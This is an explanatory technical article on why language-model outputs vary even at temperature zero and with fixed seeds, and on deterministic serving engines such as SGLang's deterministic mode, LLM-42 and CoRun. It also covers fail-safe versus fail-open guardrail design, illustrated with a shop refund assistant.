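# Deterministic behaviour and fail-safe defaults in software built around language models

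## How a language model produces text, and what its wrapper can promise

A large language model takes a piece of text and computes how likely each possible fragment is to come next. Chatbots, coding assistants and customer-service agents combine such a model with ordinary software, called the wrapper, which assembles each request, sends it to the model, reads the output and acts on it by showing a reply, storing a record or paying out money. Programmers expect ordinary software to be deterministic, meaning that the same input produces the same output. A language model can answer the same request differently each time, so developers must decide how much of that variation to remove and how to contain the rest. They must also decide what the software does when one of its parts times out, crashes or returns nonsense. A design is fail-safe if such a failure leaves the system in a harmless condition.

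### From logits to a token

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, often with tens of thousands of entries or more. At each step the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The software turns the logits into probabilities, picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A reply of 300 tokens takes 300 rounds, and each token picked becomes part of the input to all later rounds.

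For example, a customer tells an online shop's refund assistant that an £80 kettle arrived broken. The model's output so far ends in "Decision:". To keep the sums short, this example assumes that only three tokens can follow: "approve" with a logit of 2, "deny" with 1 and "escalate" with 0. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, which gives 7.389, 2.718 and 1, and divides each result by their total, 11.107. The probabilities are 0.665 for "approve", 0.245 for "deny" and 0.090 for "escalate".

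Temperature, written T, is a number by which the software divides every logit before it applies softmax:

P(token) = exp(logit / T) ÷ (the sum of exp(logit / T) over all tokens)

A low temperature widens the gaps between the probabilities and a high one narrows them.

| Token | Logit | T = 0 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| approve | 2 | always chosen | 0.867 | 0.665 | 0.506 |
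| deny | 1 | never chosen | 0.117 | 0.245 | 0.307 |
| escalate | 0 | never chosen | 0.016 | 0.090 | 0.186 |

The formula is undefined at T = 0 because it would require dividing by zero, but as T gets closer to zero, it increasingly favours the token with the highest logit. "Approve" is 2.7 times as likely as "deny" at T = 1 and about 22,000 times as likely at T = 0.1. Software therefore treats a temperature of zero as an instruction to skip the draw and take the token with the highest logit, a method known as greedy decoding. Roitman (2026) classes greedy decoding as deterministic in the textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*. This is true of the selection rule, since the same logits lead to the same pick, but Anthropic and Google Cloud both warn their customers that replies can still vary a little at temperature zero. Greedy decoding also doesn't improve accuracy. The model in the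 example still puts a third of its probability on tokens other than "approve", but the output at temperature zero doesn't show that uncertainty.

At any temperature above zero, the software samples by drawing a number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.665 selects "approve", one from 0.665 to 0.910 selects "deny", and anything higher selects "escalate". A pseudorandom generator produces these numbers by computing a random-looking sequence from a starting number called the seed. The same seed gives the same sequence, so sampling with a fixed seed should be repeatable even at a high temperature.

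Sampling with a fixed seed is repeatable only if the probabilities also stay the same. Suppose the random draw is 0.66524 and the boundary between "approve" and "deny" is 0.665241, so the model picks "approve" and the customer gets the money. Lowering the logit of "approve" by one hundred-thousandth moves the boundary to 0.665239. The same draw now produces "deny", and the rest of the reply continues from a refusal. Longer replies have more tokens that could change in this way. If each token had a one-in-a-thousand chance of coming out differently, a 500-token reply would match the previous one only about 61% of the time. Microsoft reports that a larger limit on output length generally makes responses from its hosted models less deterministic, even with a fixed seed.

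Providers therefore make only limited promises about reproducibility. In guidance from November 2023, OpenAI described seeded sampling as a best effort and supplied a fingerprint, a code that changes when the company alters its serving configuration. It said outputs would "mostly" be identical if the seed, parameters and fingerprint all matched. Cohere goes further and tells developers that consecutive requests with the same seed will produce the same tokens, but adds that a model update may invalidate the seed.

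Some of these controls are now disappearing, so a wrapper that relies on them for predictability can lose that predictability without any change to its own code. According to the *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to many companies' models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 no longer supports temperature, and OpenRouter ignores any value that a wrapper sends. In the forum thread *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*, users of the code editor Cursor report that requests to Claude Opus 4.7 on Amazon's Bedrock service failed because the editor was still sending a temperature. In the thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported that the seed was marked as deprecated in one of the company's interfaces and absent from its newer one.

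### Four promises that share one word

"Deterministic" can mean at least four things when it describes this kind of software. The refund assistant could be deterministic in any one of these four senses without being deterministic in the other three.

Bitwise determinism means that the same request to the same model on the same system always produces the same output and the same intermediate numbers, down to the last bit. An assistant with only this property would answer the kettle message with the same paragraph every time, but that paragraph might be wrong, and it might be free prose from which the payment program cannot reliably extract an amount. If one customer writes "came broken" and another writes "arrived broken", they have sent different requests and could still receive opposite decisions.

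A wrapper can promise that every reply will have the same structure. The shop can write a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields, types and values that an output may contain, and require every reply to be a record with a decision, an amount and a reason. Constrained decoding enforces this by blocking, at each step, every token that would break the format. As Roitman notes, this guarantees only valid syntax. The kettle message could produce "approve, £80" on Monday and "deny, £0" on Tuesday, and both records would fit the schema.

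A wrapper can promise to apply the same rule to every action the model proposes, but the outcome can still vary with the model's reply. Suppose a payment program refuses any automatic refund above £50. If the model proposes £80 in one run and £45 in the next, the program stops the first refund and pays the second, even when the customer and the kettle are the same. It is hard to make sure that every action is checked. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial paper on controlling access to stored data, called this requirement complete mediation and extended it to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. They were also wary of programs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. For the shop, this means that a script which reissues interrupted payments after a crash must also apply the £50 rule, and that the program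 can't rely on this morning's approval if a clerk has since refunded the kettle by telephone.

The last property is responding to every failure in the same way. Whenever a component breaks down, the wrapper might send the case to a staff queue and send the customer a fixed notice. It could do this reliably even if, on ordinary days, the assistant's wording, format and sums all varied and no rule capped the payments. Conversely, an assistant with identical outputs, valid records and a firm cap may have no plan for when the order database is down, so that one part of the code treats the missing order as worth £0 and another skips the check.

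The wrapper has more control over some of these guarantees than others. Bit-identical output depends on whoever runs the model. Structure depends partly on them too, though a wrapper can always check for and reject a reply that does not fit. The rule on actions and the response to failure are written in ordinary code, so a competent programmer can make both hold for any reply the model might return.

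### Allow, deny, no verdict

A guardrail is a check, by fixed rules or by a model, that decides whether an input, output or action may pass. In running software, it has three outcomes: allow, deny, and no verdict. "No verdict" covers every case in which the wrapper doesn't get a usable "allow" or "deny".

Suppose the shop adds a fraud check that reads each refund request before any money moves. It can fail to give a verdict in several ways:

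- The wrapper allots the check two seconds, and two seconds pass without a reply (a timeout).
- The service that runs the check is down (an outage).
- The wrapper expects the single word "allow" or "deny" and receives "This request seems mostly fine" (an unreadable reply).
- A customer pastes in sixty pages of correspondence, more than the check can take in. Cutting the text short would produce an answer, but only about the part that remained.
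- The check returns a fraud probability of 0.52, which is barely better than a coin toss.

Low confidence differs from the other cases because nothing has broken. Somebody has to decide beforehand that scores between, say, 0.4 and 0.6 count as no verdict. Without such a band, a cut-off at 0.5 produces the same denial for a score of 0.52 as for 0.99.

A guardrail fails open if the wrapper lets the content or action through when there is no verdict, and fails closed if the wrapper blocks it. Programmers can make this choice without noticing. One may write code that stops a refund if the check replies "deny", and another may write code that pays the refund if the check replies "allow". The two programs behave identically as long as the check returns one of those words, so tests with normal replies won't reveal the difference. If the check returns an empty reply, the first program fails open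 and pays the refund, while the second fails closed and doesn't pay it.

### Refusal by default, and what it leaves undecided

The preference for the second program dates back to at least 1965. One of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight design principles, fail-safe defaults, is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion," which means that a system denies access unless someone has explicitly granted it. They credited the principle to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965.

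They gave two reasons. First, the designers of a large system will not have thought properly about every object, and refusing by default covers the ones they overlooked. Second, mistakes are easier to notice in a mechanism that grants permission, because it tends to fail by refusing people who should get in, and they complain. A mechanism that lists exclusions tends to fail by admitting people who should stay out, which can go unnoticed in normal use. Suppose the shop starts selling gift cards and nobody updates the assistant. If it works from a list of refundable goods, it refuses gift-card refunds and customers object within days. If it works from a list of non-refundable goods, it refunds gift cards that their owners have already spent, and nobody complains.

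The paper argues that refusal is safe because someone will quickly detect a wrongful one. This argument is weaker wherever people who are wrongly refused give up and leave. Saltzer and Schroeder thought their principles were most useful as warnings, not as absolute rules, and that a violation was a reason to review the design.

"Fail-safe default" and "fail closed" mean different things, though many engineers use them interchangeably. Under the 1975 principle of fail-safe defaults, a working mechanism refuses any request that nobody has authorised. A system fails closed if it refuses requests when a check returns no result. Suppose a shop refunds only the goods on a list kept on a server, but pays every refund when the server is unreachable. It refuses by default but fails open. Another shop that refunds everyone except accounts on a fraud list, and halts all refunds if the list will not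 load, permits by default but fails closed.

Neither idea guarantees a safe state, the condition that does least harm when normal operation cannot continue. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles*, a later review of the 1975 list, illustrates fail-safe defaults with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot use to enter and insiders may use only in an emergency. Blocking the exit completely would trap people in a fire. The refund assistant has a milder version of this problem. If the customer's right to return the kettle expires at midnight and the fraud check is down, a flat refusal may cost an honest person £80. Recording the request with its time of arrival and holding it for a member of staff leaves the customer's claim intact without committing the shop to a refund.

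### Misses and false blocks

A guardrail that returns a verdict can still be wrong in two ways. It can let a harmful item through, which is a miss (false negative), or stop a harmless one, which is a false block (false positive). The miss rate is the share of harmful items it lets through, and the false block rate is the share of harmless items it stops.

The denominators matter because harmful items are usually rare. Suppose the shop receives 10,000 refund requests, of which 100 are fraudulent, and the fraud check misses 10% of the fraudulent requests and wrongly blocks 2% of the honest ones. It stops 90 fraudulent requests and lets 10 through, but it also blocks 198 honest ones. More than two thirds of the requests it blocks are therefore honest, despite the low false-block rate.

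Missing verdicts add to either the misses or the false blocks, depending on how the software treats them. Suppose the check times out on a further 100 requests in the same mix. Letting them all through (failing open) admits one fraud, while blocking them all (failing closed) stops 99 honest customers. Failing closed is the better policy only if a miss does the shop more than 99 times as much harm as a false block, which is plausible if the miss leaks a medical file but doubtful if it only loses the shop a kettle.

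That calculation assumes that honest and fraudulent requests are equally likely to time out, but an attacker can change that. If very long messages make the check time out, and the shop fails open, fraudsters will learn to send very long messages. Once half of the requests without a verdict are fraudulent, failing closed is cheaper if a miss costs more than a false block. But attackers can exploit failing closed too, since anyone who can overload the check can stop refunds for everybody. Saltzer and Schroeder called this unauthorised denial of use and listed it as one of three basic kinds of security violation, along with the unauthorised release and the unauthorised modification of information.

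## Why the same prompt gives different answers at temperature zero

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt at temperature zero, even though greedy decoding involves no random draw. Horace He tested this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. The company gave the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 1,000 times at temperature zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

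All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At token 103, 992 of them continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Those eight can account for at most eight of the 80 versions, so the other 992 must have split into at least 72 versions later. The company then replaced the routines for three operations with ones that always add their numbers in the same order, and all 1,000 texts were identical.

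### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves the total at 1,000. If the machine adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010.

The same thing happens in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic when the numbers differ enough in size. In Python, (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 gives 0, because 0.1 + 1e20 is rounded to 1e20 (a 1 followed by twenty zeros). Moving the brackets to 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab also took eight numbers whose exact total is zero, added them in 10,000 shuffled orders and got 102 different totals.

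Language models are more sensitive to the order of addition because they commonly run in BF16, a 16-bit format in which the next number after 1 is 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and the total of 1.0043 rounds up to 1.0078. If the sum starts with 0.0016 and 1, both small numbers are lost to rounding and the answer is 1. In FP32, a 32-bit format, the two orders give the same result.

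### How other people's requests change the order

A server groups requests into a batch and computes the next token for all of them together, because running the model for one request at a time would waste most of the hardware. Requests arrive and finish constantly, so a given request may share its batch with three others at night and sixty at noon.

The calculations run on a GPU, a processor with many cores that work in parallel. Each type of calculation has its own small program, called a kernel. Much of the work is adding long lists of numbers. Fast kernels divide these sums among the cores differently depending on the batch size, so a change in batch size can change the order of addition. Many standard kernels are not batch-invariant, meaning that a request's numerical results can depend on which other requests share the batch.

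Thinking Machines Lab multiplied a single row of numbers by a matrix, then multiplied the same row by the same matrix as the first row in a batch of 2,048. The two answers for that row should have been equal, but they differed by as much as 1,669. The entries ran from −1,000 to 1,000 and the running totals could reach about a billion, so the difference was under two parts in a million. Repeating either calculation gave exactly the same answer.

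The company traced the problem to three operations.

A model represents each token as a long row of numbers and repeatedly rescales that row, a step called normalisation. The usual method, RMSNorm, divides the row by its root mean square, which requires adding up the squares of all its numbers. If there are at least as many rows as cores, each core can add up a whole row by itself. If there are fewer, some cores would sit idle, so a fast kernel splits each row among several cores and then combines their partial totals.

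In matrix multiplication, each number in the output is a sum of products. The kernel cuts the output into rectangular tiles and gives each tile to a core. An output of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers makes only 64 tiles of 128 by 128, too few to keep a large GPU busy, so the kernel may also split the sums inside each tile among several cores. GPUs also have special instructions for multiplying whole tiles, and different instructions can add in different orders. A kernel may switch to an instruction for smaller tiles when the batch is small, and for a batch of one the fastest kernels usually don't use these instructions.

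**Attention** combines information from the earlier tokens of a text, so its sums grow with the text. These sums depend on the batch and on how the server splits the text. Servers cache their results for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. Suppose a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens, with 80 tokens in the cache and 48 new ones. If it handles the two groups separately, it needs three blocks for the first and two for the second. If it handles all 128 tokens together, it needs four blocks, so it groups the same numbers differently.

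Attention kernels also split their sums when the model is generating text, because a single new token leaves little other work to share among the cores. *God Does Not Play Dice* (Bao, Wang and Chen, 2026) prints the code of a kernel that calculates the number of pieces from the batch size. For long texts, its formula gives nine pieces in a batch of 8 and three in a batch of 32. The study covered kernels written by AI agents. Batch size was relevant for 83 of them, and 19 of those were not batch-invariant.

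A larger batch does not always change the output more. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compared one prompt run alone on Qwen3-8B with the same prompt in four kinds of batch. Only the batch of 8 gave a different text, starting at token 58, while batches of 32 and 128 matched the solo run. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, found that some sizes are batch-invariant by accident. With texts of 384 tokens, a batch of 16 changed the gap between the two leading logits at 54% of positions, and a batch of 32 changed it at none. With texts of 512 tokens, no batch they tried had any effect. An engineer who tests a server at only one size could therefore wrongly conclude that it is deterministic.

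### How a rounding error becomes a different text

Most rounding errors have no visible effect, because greedy decoding always picks the token with the highest logit. An error matters when the top two logits are almost tied. Yuan and colleagues give an example from two runs of the same question. In one, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In the other, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The lead of about six percentage points in the first run corresponds to a difference of only 0.125 between the logits. BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so for logits of that size a single rounding step can erase the lead.

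Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured how often the changes occur at these near-ties. They ran a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, over 32,640 positions, first with each text alone and then in batches of 32. The top token changed at 62 positions, and at all 62 the two leading logits had been less than 0.05 apart. Only 4.3% of all positions were that close. This test used FP16, a 16-bit format with finer steps than BF16. In a separate comparison of formats over the same number of positions, they counted 320 changes in BF16, 45 in FP16 and none in FP32.

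Larger models also rarely choose a different token at any one step. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) tested five models with up to 14 billion parameters on mathematics and programming problems, and found that changing the batch altered between 0.3% and 1.3% of tokens. It counted only positions where the preceding text was identical, because after the first difference the model is working from different input. In four of the five models, the replacement was always among the three highest-scoring tokens.

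These small rates add up over a whole reply. At the 0.48% rate for Llama-3.1-8B on one set of mathematics problems, a 500-token reply would be unchanged only about 9% of the time if the risk were the same at every token. The risk actually varies between tokens, but Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty still found that 53.8% of a small model's answers to school mathematics problems differed in at least one place when the batch size was 32 instead of one.

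Researchers disagree about whether errors build up before the texts split. Yuan and colleagues write that small errors accumulate as the model generates. Chu and colleagues found no build-up in the cached results for earlier tokens. The errors stayed low and steady until the first changed token, then jumped by a factor of at least 12. These results suggest that a long reply is more likely to diverge mainly because it contains more near-ties, and that the later text differs because the model is continuing from a different token.

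In the shop's refund assistant, the logits of 2 for "approve" and 1 for "deny" are far enough apart that a rounding error is very unlikely to reverse them. But if the assistant writes an explanation before its decision, a rounding error could change which of two nearly tied, harmless words it picks. That could change the reasoning that follows, and with it the logits at "Decision:".

### The older explanation: parallel threads

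Before the Feynman experiment, many engineers blamed the timing of the GPU's cores. If each core adds its share to a common total as soon as it finishes, the order of addition depends on which core is fastest, so the same program could give different answers on the same data. Yuan and colleagues describe the problem this way. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote in a blog note, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, that he too had been led to believe this.

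Thinking Machines Lab agreed that rounding was part of the cause but argued that timing was not. It multiplied the same two BF16 matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got the same bits every time, even though the cores were working in parallel. Timing can change a sum only if the kernel uses an atomic add, which guarantees that every core's share is added but not in what order. Kernels seldom need one. A large batch has enough separate sums to give each core its own, and a kernel that does split a sum can combine the parts in a fixed order with little loss of speed. According to the company, the forward pass, which is the computation that turns a text into logits, typically contains no atomic adds. In training, however, a common method for the backward pass of attention does use them.

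The repaired kernels are perhaps the best evidence against timing as the cause. They still ran in parallel, so if timing had been changing the sums, the 1,000 texts should have kept varying. Later work also supports the batch explanation. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty ran every text alone twice before putting it in a batch, and the two solo runs always matched on every token. The developers of the serving engine SGLang accepted the batch explanation in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) and built a deterministic mode based on it.

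Yuan and colleagues changed the batch size or the hardware between runs, so they would have seen differences under either explanation, and their experiments don't settle the question. Timing can still matter on a system whose kernels use atomic adds, which *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) lists as another source of variation. Bao and colleagues consider such kernels uncommon in modern systems that only generate text.

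The batch explanation implies that a server can be deterministic even though each customer sees different replies to the same prompt. The same full set of requests, arriving at the same moments, always produces the same replies, but no customer controls the other requests. This also applies to servers that use other kinds of processor.

### Causes beyond the batch size

Mixture-of-experts models contain many sub-networks and send each token to only a few of them. If each sub-network accepts a limited number of tokens per batch, tokens from one customer's request can take the last places and force another customer's token to go elsewhere. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how to check that a provider is running the model it advertises, lists this among the causes of variation. It did not add to the variation in the Feynman experiment. The Qwen model used there is a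 mixture-of-experts model, and its texts all matched once the company had repaired the kernels.

Answers can also vary with the hardware and software, because different types of GPU, and different versions of the software that drives them, use different kernels. Yuan and colleagues ran the same questions at temperature zero on twelve setups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs at a time, and three batch sizes. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which writes out long chains of reasoning, over 90% of the answers to a set of mathematics problems diverged in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. The model's score on AIME'24, a competition with 30 problems, had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the setups, or nearly three problems.

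Two copies of a model behind the same web address may use different number formats. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) compares BF16 with FP16 on six models and reports that between 49% and 100% of greedy outputs differed, depending on the model and the test. For one model, changing the format flipped 19% of final answers on a mathematics test between right and wrong.

Providers can also change what they run without telling anyone. OpenAI's fingerprint was meant to reveal such changes, but many services offer nothing similar. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks. It kept the most likely tokens from being selected, and some replies to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters as a result. In November 2025 they also compared five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B at temperature zero. Two of them, Cerebras and DeepInfra,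 placed customers' messages inside an older template with older standing instructions, so the text the model received for the same prompt depended on the provider.

### What a fixed seed controls

Setting a seed has no effect at temperature zero because there is no sampling. The answer can still change with the batch, the hardware, competition between tokens for sub-networks, or an update to the model.

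Above temperature zero, a seed makes sampling behave much like greedy decoding. Many serving engines, including the widely used vLLM, sample by a method called Gumbel-Max, which differs from the single draw between 0 and 1 described earlier but gives the same probabilities. The software generates a random number for every token in the vocabulary and picks the token with the highest total:

chosen token = the token with the largest value of (logit + T × random number)

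With a fixed seed, a small change in the logits can change the chosen token only if two totals are nearly tied. At T = 0 the random numbers have no effect, and the formula becomes greedy decoding.

To measure how well this works, Karvonen and colleagues generated texts at temperature 1 on several setups. They then passed each text through a reference setup, vLLM on one Nvidia H200 GPU, and checked whether the reference would have produced the same token at each position. Each check used the original text up to that position, so an early mismatch did not affect later comparisons.

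| How the text was generated | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same setup, same seed | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Four H200 GPUs, same seed | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| An older A100 GPU, same seed | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Hugging Face software, same seed | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| Same setup, different seed | 76% | 79% | 85% |

Changing the seed altered between 15% and 24% of tokens, while changing the hardware or software altered at most 5%. Fixing the seed therefore removes most of the variation in individual tokens, but long replies can't be reproduced reliably even if only 1% or 2% of tokens differ.

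In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens to save time, and the large model checks them all in one pass, accepting some and replacing the first one it rejects. The method preserves the large model's probabilities, but unlike ordinary sampling, it uses random numbers to accept and replace tokens, so the same seed can produce different text if the provider switches the method on. At temperature zero, the large model's top choice still decides every token, but checking several at once changes the shape of the calculation and may change the rounding. Karvonen and colleagues propose that servers record whether each token was a draft, a replacement or an extra token added after a fully accepted draft, so that someone else could replay the random draws, but they did not test the idea.

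## Serving engines that return identical output every time

A server could stop other customers' requests from affecting a reply by running every request alone, but most of its hardware would then sit idle. Engineers have developed four remedies that still let the server batch requests. These remedies treat two stages of the work differently. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once, and in decoding, it generates the reply one token per step.

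### Kernels that always add in the same order

A batch-invariant kernel divides each sum in the same way at every batch size. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *CORUN* why any such fixed rule is slow for some batch sizes. If the kernel always splits each row among cores, combining the partial totals is wasted work when there are already enough rows to keep every core busy. If it never splits a row, cores sit idle when the batch has only one.

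After Thinking Machines Lab published its kernels, the serving engines vLLM and SGLang built deterministic modes around the same method. SGLang's developers also had to change how the engine splits long prompts. Suppose two prompts of 6,000 tokens arrive together, the server can process 8,192 tokens at a time, and the attention kernel sums in blocks of 2,048 tokens. Normally the server takes all of the first prompt and 2,192 tokens of the second, which cuts the second prompt's second block after 144 tokens, at a position that depends on the first prompt's length. In deterministic mode, the server takes only whole blocks from an unfinished prompt and leaves the rest for the next round.

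LMSYS checked this mode on Qwen3-8B with 50 trials per test. The ordinary mode produced up to 18 different outputs in one test, while the deterministic mode produced a single output in every test. To measure the slowdown, the developers ran 256 requests on an H200 GPU, with prompts and replies of 1,024 to 8,192 tokens. The deterministic mode took between 24% and 55% longer than the ordinary mode with the same attention kernels. The average was 34% for the two faster sets of kernels, compared with the 61.5% slowdown that LMSYS attributes to Thinking Machines Lab's original version. In a smaller test with 16 requests on an H100, the deterministic mode generated about 1,246 tokens a second, up from 442 before the developers used CUDA graphs, which launch a recorded sequence of kernels in one go.

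The slowdown is harder to justify when few customers need determinism. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured 845 tokens a second for a batch of ten ordinary requests and 931 for eleven. When the eleventh request needed deterministic output, SGLang had to run the whole batch through its batch-invariant kernels, and the total fell to about 415, which the team describes as a 56% drop from 931. The ten ordinary requests slowed down too, although they didn't need deterministic output.

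Batch-invariant kernels also take a lot of engineering. Gond and colleagues tested one matrix multiplication from Llama-3.1-8B. Thinking Machines Lab's kernel peaked at 194 trillion operations a second, 63% below the 527 trillion of Nvidia's standard library. Closing that gap requires tuning kernels for particular models and GPUs.

Developers increasingly give such tuning to AI agents, which write a kernel, measure it and try again. They usually judge a kernel by its speed and whether its output is close enough to a reference. Bao and colleagues, who had found batch-dependent kernels among those already released, built a tool called BIEvolve that also requires kernels to be batch-invariant. It first checks the code and rejects a kernel if, for example, the number of pieces it splits a sum into depends on the batch size. If the kernel also passes the usual correctness test, BIEvolve runs the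 same input in batches of several sizes and compares the results bit for bit. Only kernels whose results match go on to the speed test. When BIEvolve rejects a kernel, it sends the agent a description of the fault so that the agent can repair it.

The team tried this with three agent frameworks, using Gemini 3.7 Flash to write the kernels and an H100 NVL GPU to run them. The share of correct final kernels with no confirmed violation rose from 67.6% to 91.9%. The average speedup over the reference implementations fell from 28.9 times to 26.5 times, so the kernels kept 91.8% of it. On a separate pool of 200 kernels, running the code in different batches caught 55% of known violations, reading the code caught 83%, and doing both caught 92%. Trying a few batch sizes is a weak test by itself. The study examined single kernels, so it doesn't show how often the remaining violations would change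 a model's text.

### LLM-42: generate quickly, then check

LLM-42 leaves the fast kernels in place and corrects their results. It relies on the fact that most kernels add in the same order whenever the batch has the same size and shape. For each request that needs determinism, the server follows these steps:

1. It runs prefill without mixing in other customers' prompts, so the first token is always the same.
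2. It generates a window of further tokens in the ordinary way, in whatever batch is running.
3. It passes the window through the model again in a batch of fixed size, filling any gaps with dummy tokens.
4. It keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, replaces the mismatched token with the one from the second pass, and discards the rest.
5. It overwrites the cached results for those tokens with the numbers from the second pass, releases the checked text and continues from there.

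Suppose the refund assistant has a checked token "The" and quickly adds "kettle arrived broken". The second pass also gives "kettle" after "The", but gives "was" after "The kettle". The server keeps "kettle", adds "was" and throws away "arrived broken". If everything had matched, the second pass would have supplied one extra token after "broken". Each check therefore adds at least one token, so the reply can't get stuck.

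Step 5 is necessary even if all the tokens match. The fast pass may have computed slightly different numbers while producing the same tokens, and those differences could change which token is chosen in a near-tie later in the reply.

The second pass is fast because it processes the tokens in parallel, as in prefill. Longer windows reduce the time per token, from as much as 0.75 milliseconds to 0.05 at 512 tokens, but one mismatch then wastes more work. At least half of the checks failed for about 40% of requests with 256-token windows, compared with only about 5% of requests with 32-token windows. Gond and colleagues therefore check short windows from several requests together.

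In the test with eleven requests, LLM-42 reached 911 tokens a second, within 3% of the 931 reached with eleven ordinary requests. The main evaluation used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on H100 GPUs, with 4,096 requests in each workload. SGLang's deterministic mode had 24% to 36% lower throughput than its ordinary mode. When a tenth of requests needed deterministic output, LLM-42 had 33% higher throughput than SGLang's deterministic mode on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, and up to 48% higher on other workloads. When every request needed it, LLM-42 was still faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on all workloads except ShareGPT, where it was 6% slower.

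The LLM-42 prototype briefly pauses every request on the server during each check, including the ordinary ones. It also can't reuse cached results from one turn of a conversation to the next, so in a long chat with the refund assistant, it would have to reprocess the whole history at every message.

### CoRun: a batch that never changes size

Zhao and colleagues' system, CoRun, uses the same property of kernels but avoids the second pass. When the batch size is fixed, most kernels compute the same result for a request regardless of its position in the batch. CoRun therefore keeps the decoding batch at a constant size, which was 256 in the evaluation. If only 200 requests are active, it fills the other 56 positions with dummy tokens.

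Prompts vary too much in length for this treatment, so CoRun pauses decoding to run prefill for one request at a time. If it has to split a long prompt, it finishes all the pieces before starting another prompt. It admits a request only if there is enough memory for the longest reply allowed, because running out later could force it to interrupt the request and recompute its cache. A few operations do depend on a request's place in the batch. CoRun stops attention kernels from splitting their sums during decoding, and it adds results from different GPUs in a fixed order. For sampling, it ties the sequence of random numbers to the request, so moving the request within the batch doesn't change the draw.

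CoRun is built on vLLM and was tested with 300 requests from each workload on Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek-V3 and Tencent's Hy3. CoRun's throughput was between 15% and 324% higher than that of vLLM's batch-invariant mode. In one decoding step with 32 requests, ordinary vLLM took 19.4 milliseconds, the batch-invariant mode 88.4 and CoRun 32.6.

CoRun's smallest gains came on BurstGPT, a record of real traffic to OpenAI models on Microsoft's Azure. With the Qwen model, ordinary vLLM finished this workload in 37 seconds and the batch-invariant mode took about 124. CoRun decoded nothing for the first 30 seconds while it processed the prompts, then reached 83% of ordinary vLLM's peak decoding speed. Towards the end, the batch held one long reply and was otherwise padding. In a test with only one active request, CoRun was slower than batch-invariant kernels once the batch had more than 64 slots. It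 suits large overnight jobs better than services where requests arrive unpredictably.

Zhao and colleagues support their claim of determinism with a short test and a proof that assumes the kernels behave as described. They ran 32 prompts alone and then together, generating up to eight tokens for each, and both the tokens and their probabilities matched exactly. Eight tokens is very few, given that the Feynman texts first differed at token 103. But comparing probabilities makes the test stricter, because it can reveal a rounding difference before any token changes.

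When every request needs determinism, Zhao and colleagues found LLM-42 slower than both CoRun and vLLM's batch-invariant mode, whereas Gond and colleagues had found it faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on most workloads. The comparisons used different engines and models, and each team was testing its own system. The choice of model probably affects the results. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, LLM-42 rejected 18% of the tokens from its fast pass on Qwen3-8B and 45% on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. They suggest that in such a model a small numerical change can send a token to a different sub-network, which performs a different calculation.

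### Vosti: determinism for the whole server

A busy server may change more than the batch size. It may also divide a prompt differently, or delete cached results to free memory and recompute them later. Suppose a customer leaves the refund chat and returns later. If the server has been quiet, it still has the numbers it computed while generating its earlier replies, but if it has been busy, it has deleted them and must run the whole conversation through prefill. If prefill and decoding use different arithmetic, the next reply starts from different numbers, even though the conversation is the same. A batch-invariant kernel can't correct this, because it guarantees equal results only for equal inputs.

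*Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines determinism for the server as a whole. For a fixed model and deployment, any two requests with the same prompt and initial sampler state must produce bit-identical logits and identical tokens at every position that both replies reach. The definition does not mention batches or caches, so it applies to anything the server does between receiving a prompt and returning a token.

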